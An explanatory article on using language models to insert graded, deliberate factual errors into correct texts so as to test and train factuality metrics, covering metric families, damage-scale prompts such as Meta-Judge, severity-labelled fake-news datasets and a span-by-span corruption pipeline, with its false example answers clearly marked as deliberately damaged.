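# Generating graded synthetic hallucinations with language models to test and train factuality metrics

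## Factuality metrics and why they are tested on deliberately damaged text

Graded synthetic hallucinations are errors that a language model inserts on instruction, in a specified amount, into a correct text. Researchers use the resulting texts to test factuality metrics, which automatically score how accurate a piece of writing is, and to train programs that detect unsupported statements. These tools are useful because machine-written summaries and answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and checking them by hand takes time.

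A *reference text* is an answer or summary that an evaluator takes as correct, often because a person wrote it. The *source* is the document or passage that a text's statements can be checked against. The *candidate text* is the text being evaluated, which may be a system's ordinary output or a good text that somebody damaged on purpose. A candidate has *factual consistency* when its source or reference supports everything in it. A *factuality metric* is any automatic method that scores this property or, more loosely, correctness, and it becomes a *hallucination detector* when someone uses it to decide whether a text contains unsupported content. Factual consistency is narrower than truth, since a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is consistent with its source but false. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019)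 contrasts factual consistency with fact checking, which weighs a statement against all available knowledge.

An *intrinsic hallucination* contradicts the source, usually by muddling things the source mentions. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary made an intrinsic error by describing his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, as a former mayor who had won the nomination himself. Another made an extrinsic error by placing the election in 2016, a date absent from the article. The date was correct, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

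The journalist's summary of the article also gives the year. Journalists know things that an article leaves out, and annotators found unsupported words in 76.9% of the human-written summaries in the study. A reference text can therefore be true and still include details its source doesn't support, so anyone who damages reference texts can't assume the undamaged ones are clean.

### How the metrics work

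The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which Papineni (2002) describes as a measure of closeness to professional translations, takes the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of *n* words) that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. ROUGE-N takes the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and chrF counts runs of characters instead of words. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) compares the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" against the reference "police killed the gunman". Both get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L scores the first higher (0.75 against 0.5), but a single wrong word barely lowers the ROUGE-L score of a longer sentence. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel,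 Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) cites a 21-word sentence about Scotland's renewable energy output, in which swapping "increased" for "decreased" reverses the meaning. Twenty of the 21 words still match the original in order, for a ROUGE-L of about 0.95.

Embedding metrics replace exact matching with similarity. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word's context, then compares the candidate's lists with the reference's, so a synonym gets nearly full credit. BLEURT and COMET use neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate the text. These metrics handle paraphrase much better than word counts do, but Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that they still often fail to separate fluent hallucinations from true content. This is not very surprising, since "July" and "August"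 occur in much the same contexts, so a similarity measure scores a wrong month rather like a synonym.

Entailment models instead test whether one text follows from another. This task is called natural language inference (NLI), and its classifiers label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. SummaC, one such metric, scores each summary sentence for entailment against every document sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. Related metrics generate questions from the candidate and check whether the source yields the same answers. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system can get a perfect entailment score without summarizing anything by copying the document's first sentence, since any document entails its own first sentence.

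Claim-by-claim checking breaks the candidate into small statements, or *claims*, and gives a verdict on each. The open-source evaluation library Ragas contains two metrics of this type, and people confuse them easily. For the faithfulness metric, which Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced, a language model lists the statements in an answer and decides for each whether the retrieved passage supports it. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of statements. The other metric, which the documentation page Ragas' *Factual Correctness* describes, splits both the candidate and a reference text into claims. With TP for candidate claims that the reference contains, FP for candidate claims that it lacks, and FN for reference claims missing from the candidate, the metric computes

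- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height and the candidate gives only the location, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1, the default score, is 0.67. The candidate contains no errors but loses a third of the score for omitting the height, so a low score on this metric is not in itself evidence of hallucination.

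An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade a text, for instance from 0 to 10. The method is flexible and takes minutes to set up. Es and colleagues compared it with claim-by-claim checking, using GPT-3.5 for both, on pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The claim-based score matched human annotators' choice of the more faithful answer in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the 0–10 grade. GPT-3.5 is now old, and the test was easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page. A judge's prior knowledge can also affect its grades. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contradict well-known facts. In about 3% of cases, the model scored a true but unsupported summary above one that the altered article supported, compared with 0.2% for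 unaltered articles.

| Family | Examples | What the candidate is usually compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Word and character overlap | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | Reference |
| Embedding and learned similarity | BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET | Reference |
| Entailment | FactCC, SummaC | Source |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Ragas faithfulness | Source |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Ragas factual correctness | Reference |
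| LLM judge | A grading prompt | Either, depending on the prompt |

The last column shows common practice more than strict requirements. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, for example, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run BERTScore once against the reference and once against the source.

### Validation against human ratings

Evaluating a metric is called *meta-evaluation*. In the standard procedure, people rate a set of system outputs, the metric scores the same outputs, and a correlation coefficient measures how well the ratings and scores agree. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values and not on their spacing. Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share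 that they put in opposite orders. For datasets with only the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent", the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A metric's correlation with human scores depends heavily on what the raters were judging. Lin validated ROUGE with all three correlation coefficients, but the human scores measured how much of the important content a summary covered, and a metric can do well on coverage while detecting almost no errors. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark hallucinations instead, the Spearman correlation with faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the ROUGE variants and 0.19 for BERTScore. An entailment classifier had the highest correlation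 of the metrics they tried, but it was still only moderate, at 0.43.

Good human ratings take a lot of labor. Lin estimated that a simple large-scale evaluation of summaries would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. Maynez and colleagues needed three trained annotators for each of 2,500 document-summary pairs, even though each summary was a single sentence. Cheaper labor does not solve the problem, at least for factual consistency. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing but abandoned the labels as unreliable. They cite earlier work in which agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) only with 12 annotations per example.

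Existing ratings are mostly for English. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) lists RoSE, with 22,000 annotations of summaries, and MOCHA, with 40,000 judgments of answers, as the main public collections outside translation. Both are English only. The paper calls CUS-QA, which covers Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, a rare exception. There is often no data for testing whether a metric works in another language, and even within English, results on one dataset carry over poorly to others. Kulkarni and colleagues tested a classifier for unfaithful dialogue responses on several datasets. It scored 0.83 on one (weighted F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms) and 0.49 on another, below random guessing, though both consisted of dialogue.

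Ratings also become outdated as models change. Ramprasad and Wallace observe that the established benchmarks consist mainly of summaries from small models that predate current LLMs, and that newer models make different errors. A metric that caught garbled names in summaries from 2019 may do much worse on a fluent summary with one subtly wrong qualification, so metrics need to be tested again on each new generation of systems.

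### What damaged text offers instead

Deliberately damaging a reference text removes the need for human ratings. Changing one correct fact in an answer makes it less accurate, and changing a second makes it worse. The order of the versions therefore holds "by construction", as Eigler and colleagues put it, and no rater has to confirm it. The *damage level* is a number that records how much damage was intended, with 0 for a faithful paraphrase. When it replaces a human rating, it is called a *pseudo-label*. The argument is most straightforward for metrics that compare a text with a reference, because the undamaged text is then correct by definition. For metrics that compare a text with a source, the argument also assumes that the source supported the reference, and the BBC summaries show how badly that assumption can fail.

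The idea of deliberately damaging text is older than the language models now used to do it. Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, an entailment model, on examples that a program generated with simple rules. The program took single sentences from news articles and made correct examples by translating a sentence into another language and back. It made incorrect ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". In one sentence, for example, a \$12.6 million lien became \$3.45 million. The program produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them incorrect, at almost no cost. On 503 summary sentences that the researchers labeled by hand, FactCC reached 74% accuracy (balanced across the two labels), while the same base model trained on an existing human-labeled entailment dataset reached 52%, barely above chance.

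However, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, calls rule-based construction a bottleneck because it is hard to simulate every type of factual error. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as rules. The rules also leave traces that a classifier can learn to recognize without checking any facts. One published example replaces the football coach Guy Luzon with "Bordeaux".

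FactCC's labels, moreover, have only two values, so a wrong digit and an invented event get the same label. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) goes further and objects that the model cannot tell a mildly paraphrased sentence from a complete fabrication. This is too harsh, since the correct examples in training included paraphrases. Severity matters because most systems make some errors, and the people choosing between them want to know which one errs worse. A metric that gave 1.0 to every clean answer and 0.3 to every answer with a mistake, whether in one date or the whole story, would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on clean against damaged text. It would still be useless for ranking two flawed systems, and only a test with several levels of damage would show this.

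Gabriel and colleagues built an early test of that kind by injecting up to three errors into reference summaries and correlating the number of errors with the average metric score. The errors still came from rules, but the test exposed a failure in ROUGE-1. On BBC summaries with errors that did not involve names, the ROUGE-1 score against the article rose from 10.61 for the untouched summaries to 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 as the number of errors increased.

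Language models removed most of the limits on producing damaged text. They can replace a fact with a plausible falsehood in a sentence that still reads well, follow a description of severity (Eigler and colleagues use six levels), and do so in any language they write competently. In an example from Gharsallah and colleagues, the question is from whom the United States won its independence, and the original answer, about American Independence Day, starts with the Declaration's adoption on July 4, 1776. The first damaged version moves the date to August 5, the second changes the year to 1781, the third turns the federal holiday into an "unofficial event", and the last has the colonies escape from Spanish rule. The first three still answer the question correctly, so damage to the text as a whole is different from damage to the answer, and a metric may reasonably track either.

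Errors made to order may also differ from *natural hallucinations*, which a model produces while doing its task without being told to err. BUMP, a set of 889 summary pairs with one error each, uses only human-written errors because, as Gharsallah and colleagues report, model-made errors differed systematically from human ones. Testing also risks circularity if the same model damages the text and grades it. A program that swaps one number makes a known change, but a language model told to do moderate damage may do more or less, or may alter a detail without changing the meaning. The pseudo-label then records only the damage requested, so its accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the request.

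## Writing a damage scale into a prompt

In Eigler and colleagues' Meta-Judge procedure, a language model receives a reference text and a damage level from 0 to 5, and writes one version of the text with that level of damage. The name is slightly misleading because the model does not grade anything. The instructions, about 300 words long, determine most of what the resulting labels mean.

### The parts of the prompt

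The prompt for CUS-QA, a collection of questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge, begins by assigning the model the role of a "Semantic Corruption Engine" whose task is to modify the reference answer to the requested level and return a single text. The role makes clear that the errors are intentional. Without it, a model trained to be accurate might treat the task as ordinary rewriting and leave the facts intact.

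The prompt then tells the model to treat the reference answer as the absolute truth, agreeing with it at level 0 and contradicting it at level 5. References are sometimes wrong, and a model may remember a different answer from its training. Without this rule, it could "correct" the reference at level 0 and introduce a difference into a text labeled "undamaged". The rule defines damage as distance from the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

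Eigler and colleagues also supply the question, so that the model can infer the topic, gender and grammatical context. Gender matters because Czech past-tense verbs agree with their subjects. If the model replaces a male director with a female one, the verb has to change too, or the answer will contain a grammatical error as well as the factual one.

Two constraints follow the six level definitions. The output must be in the same language and script as the reference, since a model given English instructions might switch to English, and most metrics would then give it a low score for reasons unrelated to the facts. The model must also return only the text, because the metrics would otherwise score an opening like "Here is the damaged version" along with the answer.

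Eigler and colleagues ran the prompt on three models with downloadable weights: Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Qwen 3 30B from Alibaba. All three date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current models, which would probably follow the definitions more closely. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The same request should therefore produce the same text every time, so anyone with the prompt and the weights can rebuild the dataset. The drawback is that each model writes only one version of an answer per level, and its error is likely to be predictable.

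### Six levels for an answer

The table gives shortened versions of the CUS-QA definitions and applies them to an illustrative example. The question is "Who designed the Sydney Opera House, and when did it open?" The reference answer is "Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed it, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1973."

| Level | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: paraphrase | Reword the answer and keep its exact meaning | The building is the work of Jørn Utzon, an architect from Denmark, and Queen Elizabeth II inaugurated it on 20 October 1973. |
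| 1: surface simplification | Keep the answer true, but drop minor adjectives, generalize numbers or simplify the phrasing | Architect Jørn Utzon designed it, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it in 1973. |
| 2: omission | Remove a specific detail, such as a name, date or place, so that the answer is vaguer but still true | A Danish architect designed it, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1973. |
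| 3: minor error | Replace one specific detail with a plausible but wrong one | Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed it, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1976. |
| 4: major error | Swap the main subject or object for something related but clearly wrong | Danish architect Arne Jacobsen designed it, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1973. |
| 5: total fabrication | Write a fluent, confident answer that is completely wrong | Australian engineer John Bradfield designed it, and Prime Minister Robert Menzies opened it on 2 March 1959. |

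The levels are different kinds of edit, and only the edits from level 3 upward make the answer false. The model also starts from the reference each time, not from the version one level down, so the damage does not accumulate. In the example, the level 3 answer includes the architect's name, which the level 2 answer left out. The argument that the versions are ordered by construction works best when each version adds an error to the last, so it is weaker here. Somebody has to decide whether a missing architect is better or worse than a date that is three years off, and a reader who mainly wanted to know the architect would prefer the level 3 answer. Eigler and colleagues settle the question by convention, ranking every falsehood as worse than every omission.

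Levels 1 and 2 are also hard to separate. In the example, the level 1 answer has lost the nationality, the day and the month, while the level 2 answer has lost only a name. Most people would probably still agree that level 2 is worse, because the name is half of what the question asked for, but the definitions alone don't guarantee that ranking.

Level 0 is a paraphrase because an exact copy would have a ROUGE-1 score of 1, which would hide the metric's failure in this example. The correct level 0 answer above contains 12 of the reference's 16 words and scores 0.75, while the wrong level 3 answer contains 15 and scores 0.94.

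### Why each level needs a description

Six levels is a design choice, and Eigler and colleagues note that any range would work in principle. But the prompt has to describe every level, and with many levels the descriptions begin to overlap. For instance, a new level between 3 and 4 might call for two minor errors, but in an answer with only two facts, that would already be close to total fabrication.

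*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024), a study of style control, examines whether models can follow a numbered scale. It defines the goal as a correlation between the number in the request and the strength of the attribute in the text. Ideally the number could take any real value, but the study uses ten degrees, from 0 to 9. Because there is no standard for measuring an attribute's absolute strength, the evaluation compares texts in pairs.

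Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, gave three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters a five-level scale for each of six qualities, including humor, formality and clarity. GPT-4.1 compared the outputs in pairs, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the requested levels. For five of the qualities, the average Spearman correlation was between 0.66 and 1.00, depending on the model and the task, but for clarity it ranged from −0.02 to 0.92. The models followed a scale less closely when the prompt included a second one. For stories by Gemma 3 12B, the correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the model also had to hold politeness at a set level.

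None of these qualities is factual damage, so the results are only indirect evidence. They suggest that models handle a scale well when it is clear what "more" would look like. The drop with two scales may also occur with damage prompts, because these often require the model to hold length or fluency constant while it changes the facts.

Meta-Judge also needs each damage level to mean roughly the same thing for every answer, because Eigler and colleagues pool the damaged versions of all the answers in a dataset into one correlation. Labroo and colleagues needed only good ordering within each set, since they ranked the five versions of each text separately and averaged the correlations. In Meta-Judge, each damaged text comes from a separate request, so the model cannot compare it with anything else it has written. Describing the levels in the prompt makes them comparable across answers. Given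 only the number 3, the model might change one date in the first answer and invent a whole story in the second.

Eigler and colleagues also wrote five alternative sets of definitions for the Czech questions. One set is terse, another names level 5 "Lie", and a third marks levels 0 to 2 as true and levels 3 to 5 as false. The rewording had little effect on the results.

Coarser scales are easier to describe. The prompt in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) has only two levels of damage. The model changes "some minor but important information" for a minor hallucination and makes substantial, noticeable changes for a major one, and both must stay believable. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine answers, minor hallucinations and major hallucinations, and participants' truthfulness ratings followed the intended order. So readers can perceive this type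 of scale, though it has half as many levels as Meta-Judge's.

### How the scale changes with the task

For MOCHA, the English reading-comprehension collection, the passage replaces the reference answer as the standard of truth, and any deviation from the passage counts as damage. This rule is safer when a reference answer contains details that its source does not support, as many of the BBC summaries did. The level 5 answer may contradict the passage or lack any support in it, so the level covers both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, whereas the CUS-QA prompt calls for a contradiction at that level. At every level, the answer must still try to address the question, which rules out refusals and changes of subject.

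The prompts for summarization and translation differ more.

| Level | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep 100% of the facts in a paraphrase | Write another valid translation with perfect grammar |
| 1 | Keep 80%: blur details, so that "David Ospina" becomes "the goalkeeper" | Keep the meaning, but add a visible error in spelling, punctuation, capitalization or agreement |
| 2 | Keep 60%: replace minor facts with generic filler | Leave out a detail or nuance |
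| 3 | Keep 40%: swap key people, teams or other entities | Mistranslate one noun or verb, so that "car" becomes "truck" |
| 4 | Keep 20%: describe a different outcome or event with the same entities | Swap subject and object, negate the main verb or change the tense drastically |
| 5 | Keep 0%: write a fluent summary without any of the original facts | Write a fluent sentence unrelated to the original |

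The summarization levels imitate the human ratings in RoSE, the English summarization collection. Its annotators checked which claims from the reference summary also appeared in the candidate. The scale therefore measures recall, and a vague summary counts as damaged even if everything in it is true. The damaged summary's word count must be within 10% of the reference's, and the model may not simply delete sentences. Without these rules, more damaged summaries would tend to be shorter, and a metric could seem to detect errors when it was responding to length.

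The percentages look more exact than they are. The prompt does not list the facts in the reference or have the model count them. A summary with three facts can keep 100%, 67%, 33% or none of them, so it cannot keep 80% or 60%. The percentage can also conflict with the type of edit beside it. If every sentence of a summary is about Chelsea, swapping that name makes all of them false, but level 3 is supposed to leave 40% of the facts true.

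For translation, the original sentence and the reference translation together define the correct meaning. Eigler and colleagues instruct the model not to improve the text, and from level 1 upward the output must differ from the reference. Both are sensible precautions against the model leaving a good sentence unchanged. Level 1 is odd, however, because it damages the grammar but not the meaning. A metric that checked only meaning would rightly give levels 0 and 1 the same score, but would be penalized for it under this scale.

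Depending on the task, a damage level of 1 can mean a less precise answer, a summary with a fifth of its facts blurred or a translation with a spelling mistake, so comparing the numbers across tasks makes little sense. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions are specific to each task, and that anyone applying the method to a new task must use knowledge of the field to design suitable damage.

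### Adding worked examples

Eigler and colleagues used two forms of each prompt. The zero-shot form contains only the instructions and definitions. The few-shot form adds three examples the researchers wrote by hand, one each for levels 0, 3 and 5. Levels 1, 2 and 4 have no example, so the model has to rely on their definitions.

In the CUS-QA examples, the level 3 answer gives Košice instead of Bratislava as the capital of Slovakia. The level 5 answer is more absurd. It gives Ostrava as the capital of the Czech Republic and says the city is "known for its beaches" (in translation), although it is nowhere near a sea.

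Some of the other examples fit their levels badly. In the reading-comprehension prompt, the level 3 answer is that photosynthesis takes place in the mitochondria, and the level 5 answer is that the largest animal is the African elephant. Both answers swap a single term, so the same kind of edit has two different labels. Very short answers blur the levels in general. The translation scale allows one mistranslated word at level 3, but the example turns a red car into a blue bicycle. The level 3 summarization example swaps Chelsea and Arsenal, replaces both players, and moves the collision from inside the penalty box to outside it. Hardly any fact survives, although the definition calls for 40%.

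The examples helped some generators and hurt others. Eigler and colleagues measured the effect with the meta-correlation, the agreement between the ranking of metrics on damaged text and their ranking on human ratings (1 is perfect).

| Generator | Czech CUS-QA, zero-shot | Czech CUS-QA, few-shot | RoSE, zero-shot | RoSE, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.827 | 0.895 | 0.453 | 0.473 |
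| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.777 | 0.917 | 0.327 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.956 | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.833 |

On the Czech questions, adding examples improved the results of both Llama models and worsened Qwen's. On summaries, Qwen's results improved and Llama 3.3 70B's fell almost to zero. Eigler and colleagues note that few-shot prompting is not always better, but they do not explain the pattern. One possible reason is that when an example does not match its definition, some models follow the example and others follow the definition. Nobody has tested this. Since the effect of examples varies, it makes sense to try prompts with and without them before generating a large dataset.

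### Severity levels for fabricated news

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, wrote severity into a prompt in another way. They built a dataset of 12,013 news texts in English, Russian and Kazakh, with 3,712 articles from news sites in Kazakhstan and 8,301 altered versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 altered the English articles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite altered the Russian and Kazakh ones. Because the project is about spoken news, the researchers also converted the texts to synthetic speech and transcribed it automatically.

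Each altered article has a type and a severity (mild, moderate or severe). A contradiction conflicts with the original article, while a fabrication adds plausible details that the article does not contain. A context inconsistency distorts the logic, timeline or causes of the events but leaves all the numbers unchanged. A mild fabrication contains small errors, such as a slightly wrong date or name, that don't affect the article's overall message. A moderate one contains several invented statements that subtly distort the context. For a severe fabrication, the model rewrites the article around clearly false or unverifiable claims. The number of errors and their importance therefore increase together. The scale has no equivalent of Meta-Judge's omissions.

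The instructions put the model in the role of a professional news editor and divide the work into five steps:

1. Extract the story, facts, entities and context from the article.
2. Create a version at the requested severity.
3. Rate that version from "Very Low" to "Very High" on seven qualities, including factual accuracy, credibility and fluency.
4. Identify the fabricated sentences and explain how they deviate from the original.
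5. Provide the full text of the altered article.

Meta-Judge's generator returns only the damaged text, so finding the changes requires comparing it with the reference. The fourth step here produces a record of the changes, which is useful but not fully reliable, since a model can miss its own errors or describe a change it did not make. The record also comes before the full text in the reply, so it may be partly a plan that the final article does not follow exactly. Because a model's assessment of its own output is not independent evidence, Aristombayeva and colleagues had two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat, check a sample of 216 altered articles.

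The two judges agreed closely on factual accuracy, with a weighted kappa of 0.875. Aristombayeva and colleagues conclude that the intended damage is present, which seems right, but the evidence for three distinct levels is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's average factual accuracy rating for fabrications in both English and Russian was 2.0 at the mild and moderate levels and 1.0 at the severe level. In Kazakh, moderate fabrications scored slightly higher than mild ones (1.88 against 1.62), although each average covers only eight articles. Ratings for contradictions fell with severity in English and Kazakh, but mild contradictions already averaged 1.75 or below, which left little room for a further drop.

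The judges' prompt also stated the intended severity of each article, which could have led the judges to rate articles labeled severe lower, so their ratings are not a blind test of the levels. In English fabrications, Claude's average fluency rating also dropped from 4.0 at the mild level to 2.88 at the severe level, so a metric could respond to the clumsier writing without detecting any false statements.

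The definitions changed during the project. For the Russian and Kazakh fabrications, the researchers added an instruction to keep severe versions realistic and avoid fantastical claims, but the judges' definition of a severe fabrication still included them. "Severe" therefore means something somewhat different in English than in the other two languages, and a comparison between languages also reflects the difference between generators.

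Aristombayeva and colleagues then fine-tuned four multilingual text classifiers to detect the alterations without access to the original articles. On written text, the classifiers distinguished altered from unaltered articles with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.89 (averaged over the two classes). Classifying severity was harder. Three of the classifiers scored between 0.59 and 0.66, and the fourth, ReMBERT, did no better than always giving the same answer, which scores about 0.17. They also tested five small audio-language models without training them for the task. Only Gemma 3n beat the corresponding baseline for detecting alterations, and it did so on transcripts.

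The detection scores have a serious confound. People wrote all the unaltered articles and language models wrote all the altered ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing machine-written prose. To measure this, Aristombayeva and colleagues told Gemini to rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. The ReMBERT classifier flagged 35% of the originals as hallucinated and 100% of the rewrites. The mDeBERTa classifier flagged 22% of the originals and 59% of the rewrites, still well below the 89% it flagged of the deliberately altered articles.

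The classifiers had learned more than machine style, however, since they flagged 100% and 96% of the human-written false stories collected from a Kazakhstani fact-checking site, though these stories may also differ from ordinary news in tone and origin. Meta-Judge's level 0, an undamaged paraphrase, largely avoids confusing machine style with falsehood, because the same model writes it and the damaged versions. Other graded training datasets would benefit from including such a paraphrase.

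A scale can also grade how hard an error is to spot, rather than how severe it is. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered samples in English and Chinese, into obvious, moderate and subtle. A wildly wrong number is obvious, and an invented detail that is difficult to verify is subtle, even if it misleads readers more. A detector should catch more of the obvious errors, but there is no reason to expect a metric of severity to follow the same order. For the text part of the benchmark, Qiu and colleagues had models alter designated passages and kept the original wording next to the new wording, which records the changes more reliably than the model's own explanation would.

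The prompt in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) has no damage scale. The model acts as a "factual corruption generator" and rewrites a correct answer so that it contains two or three factual errors but remains fluent, confident and plausible. The prompt doesn't specify how serious the errors should be, only how many to include, which a reader can check by counting.

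## Setting severity by counting the facts that are changed

In Gharsallah and colleagues' pipeline, a program chooses which facts to change, and the language model only supplies false replacements. Severity then depends on how many facts the program has marked, so nobody has to define minor and major errors in words. If a prompt only specifies two or three errors, by contrast, the model chooses which facts to change. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues first described the pipeline at a workshop in Marseille, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025). The 2026 English paper reports the same experiments but discusses more of the earlier research.

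### Choosing the facts

The pipeline turns a question and its reference answer into five answers, A0 to A4. A language model first paraphrases the reference to produce A0, then edits copies of A0 to produce the other four. All five therefore share the same wording except where the model has changed a fact. In Meta-Judge, the model rewrites the reference separately for each level, so two levels can differ in style as well as accuracy.

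Next, a parser (a program that analyses a sentence's grammar) marks the parts of A0 that probably state facts. These *factual spans* include objects and complements of the main verb, phrases of time, place or manner, descriptions attached to nouns, and numbers. In "The government announced the new policy in 2021", the parser would mark "the new policy" and "in 2021" but not "the government", because the pipeline never alters a grammatical subject. Gharsallah and colleagues call changes to the subject catastrophic. If "Maria left the room" becomes "Bob left the room", for example, the sentence is about somebody else. When a subject contains a relative clause, as in "the researchers who conducted the trial", the pipeline leaves "the researchers" unchanged but can still alter "the trial".

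The program then rules out changing any span that shares a word with the question, ignoring common words such as "the" and "why". For the question "Why is the sky blue?", it keeps "blue" unchanged, since an answer about a green sky would no longer address the question. The filter compares only words, so it also rules out spans like "sky temperature", which could be changed without taking the answer off topic.

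A language model ranks the remaining spans by importance. Its instructions are to put first whatever determines what the text is about and whom it involves, along with consequences, dates and hard numbers, and to put vague references last. The model sees the answer with its spans numbered but not the question, so it ranks spans by their importance to the text, which is not always what matters to the person asking. The program accepts a ranking only if it lists every span exactly once, and otherwise prompts the model again, which seems to happen fairly often. A sample log on the PyPI page for *TruthBench*, the researchers' software, records 52 index errors in the ranking step for 100 questions, although all 100 still produced a full set of answers.

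The program keeps only the top of the ranking. If *n* spans remain and *k* is the share to keep, the number kept is

m = ⌈k × n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten spans and *k* = 0.8, the program keeps eight. The paper is confusing about what happens to them. Its appendix describes the kept spans as content that later steps preserve, while the main text calls them the candidates for modification. The main text must be right, because Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, one of the paper's co-authors, gives 80% as the share of facts changed in A4 in a blog post on the project. That figure covers only the spans that were eligible in the first place. Since subjects and anything that echoes the question stay as they are, less than 80% of everything the answer states is altered.

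### Four rounds of errors

The program deals the kept spans into four groups, one for each damaged answer. It cuts the ranked list into rows of four and distributes each row across the groups in a zigzag, so that each group gets a mixture of important and less important spans. Suppose it has kept eight spans, numbered by rank. If the zigzag reverses direction after each row, the groups are {1, 8}, {2, 7}, {3, 6} and {4, 5}. The program then shuffles the order of the groups. One possible result is:

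| Answer | Spans changed in this round | All spans changed so far | Share of the ten eligible spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | None | 0% |
| A1 | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 20% |
| A2 | 1, 8 | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 40% |
| A3 | 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 60% |
| A4 | 2, 7 | 1 to 8 | 80% |

In each round, a language model receives the current text with the spans to change in square brackets. The other factual spans, which it must leave unchanged, are in double curly braces. For each bracketed span, the model lists two or three alternatives and picks one, then writes out the text with the replacements. Each replacement must be believable to a non-expert and of the same kind as the original, so a gas becomes another gas and a country another country. The example in the prompt changes the location of the ozone layer from the stratosphere to the troposphere.

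Each round takes the previous round's output as its input, so A2 contains the errors in A1 plus new ones. As long as each round adds at least one real error, A2 cannot be more accurate than A1. This makes the ordering much more reliable than in Meta-Judge, where a level 3 answer may restore a detail that the level 2 answer left out.

Some rounds add very little. The prompt allows changes that make the text false or misleading, or that leave out critical information. In a published example about the division of Korea, A1 contains two changes, A2 three, A3 five and A4 seven. The one change added at A2 turns "the end" of the Japanese occupation into "a shifting" of it, which is more clumsy than wrong. In an answer about tie-breaking votes in the US Senate, A1 replaces "a total of 264" votes with "approximately 264", which is still true.

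The Independence Day answer has a related problem. It contains one change at A1, four at A2, seven at A3 and ten at A4, but A1 changes the day and month of the Declaration and A2 also changes the year. A metric that checks the full date as one claim marks it false at both levels. The other two changes at A2 turn "this day" into "that moment" and "two days earlier" into "several days earlier", so a claim-by-claim metric might reasonably give A1 and A2 the same score. The Senate answer spreads changes to one date over three levels, with the year changing at A2, the month at A3 and the day at A4. The parser's spans are often smaller than what most people would call a fact, so the number of changed spans can grow while the number of false claims stays the same.

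Protecting the subject also creates contradictions. In the Independence Day answer, the subject still includes the name "Fourth of July", but the event it celebrates is now dated August 5. At A1, an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" credits it to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still names Stephen Foster, the real songwriter, as its composer. Gharsallah and colleagues concede that this example breaks their guidelines and should count as rejected. A metric could detect both errors from the inconsistency, without knowing the correct date or songwriter, so they are easier to detect than errors that fit the rest of the text.

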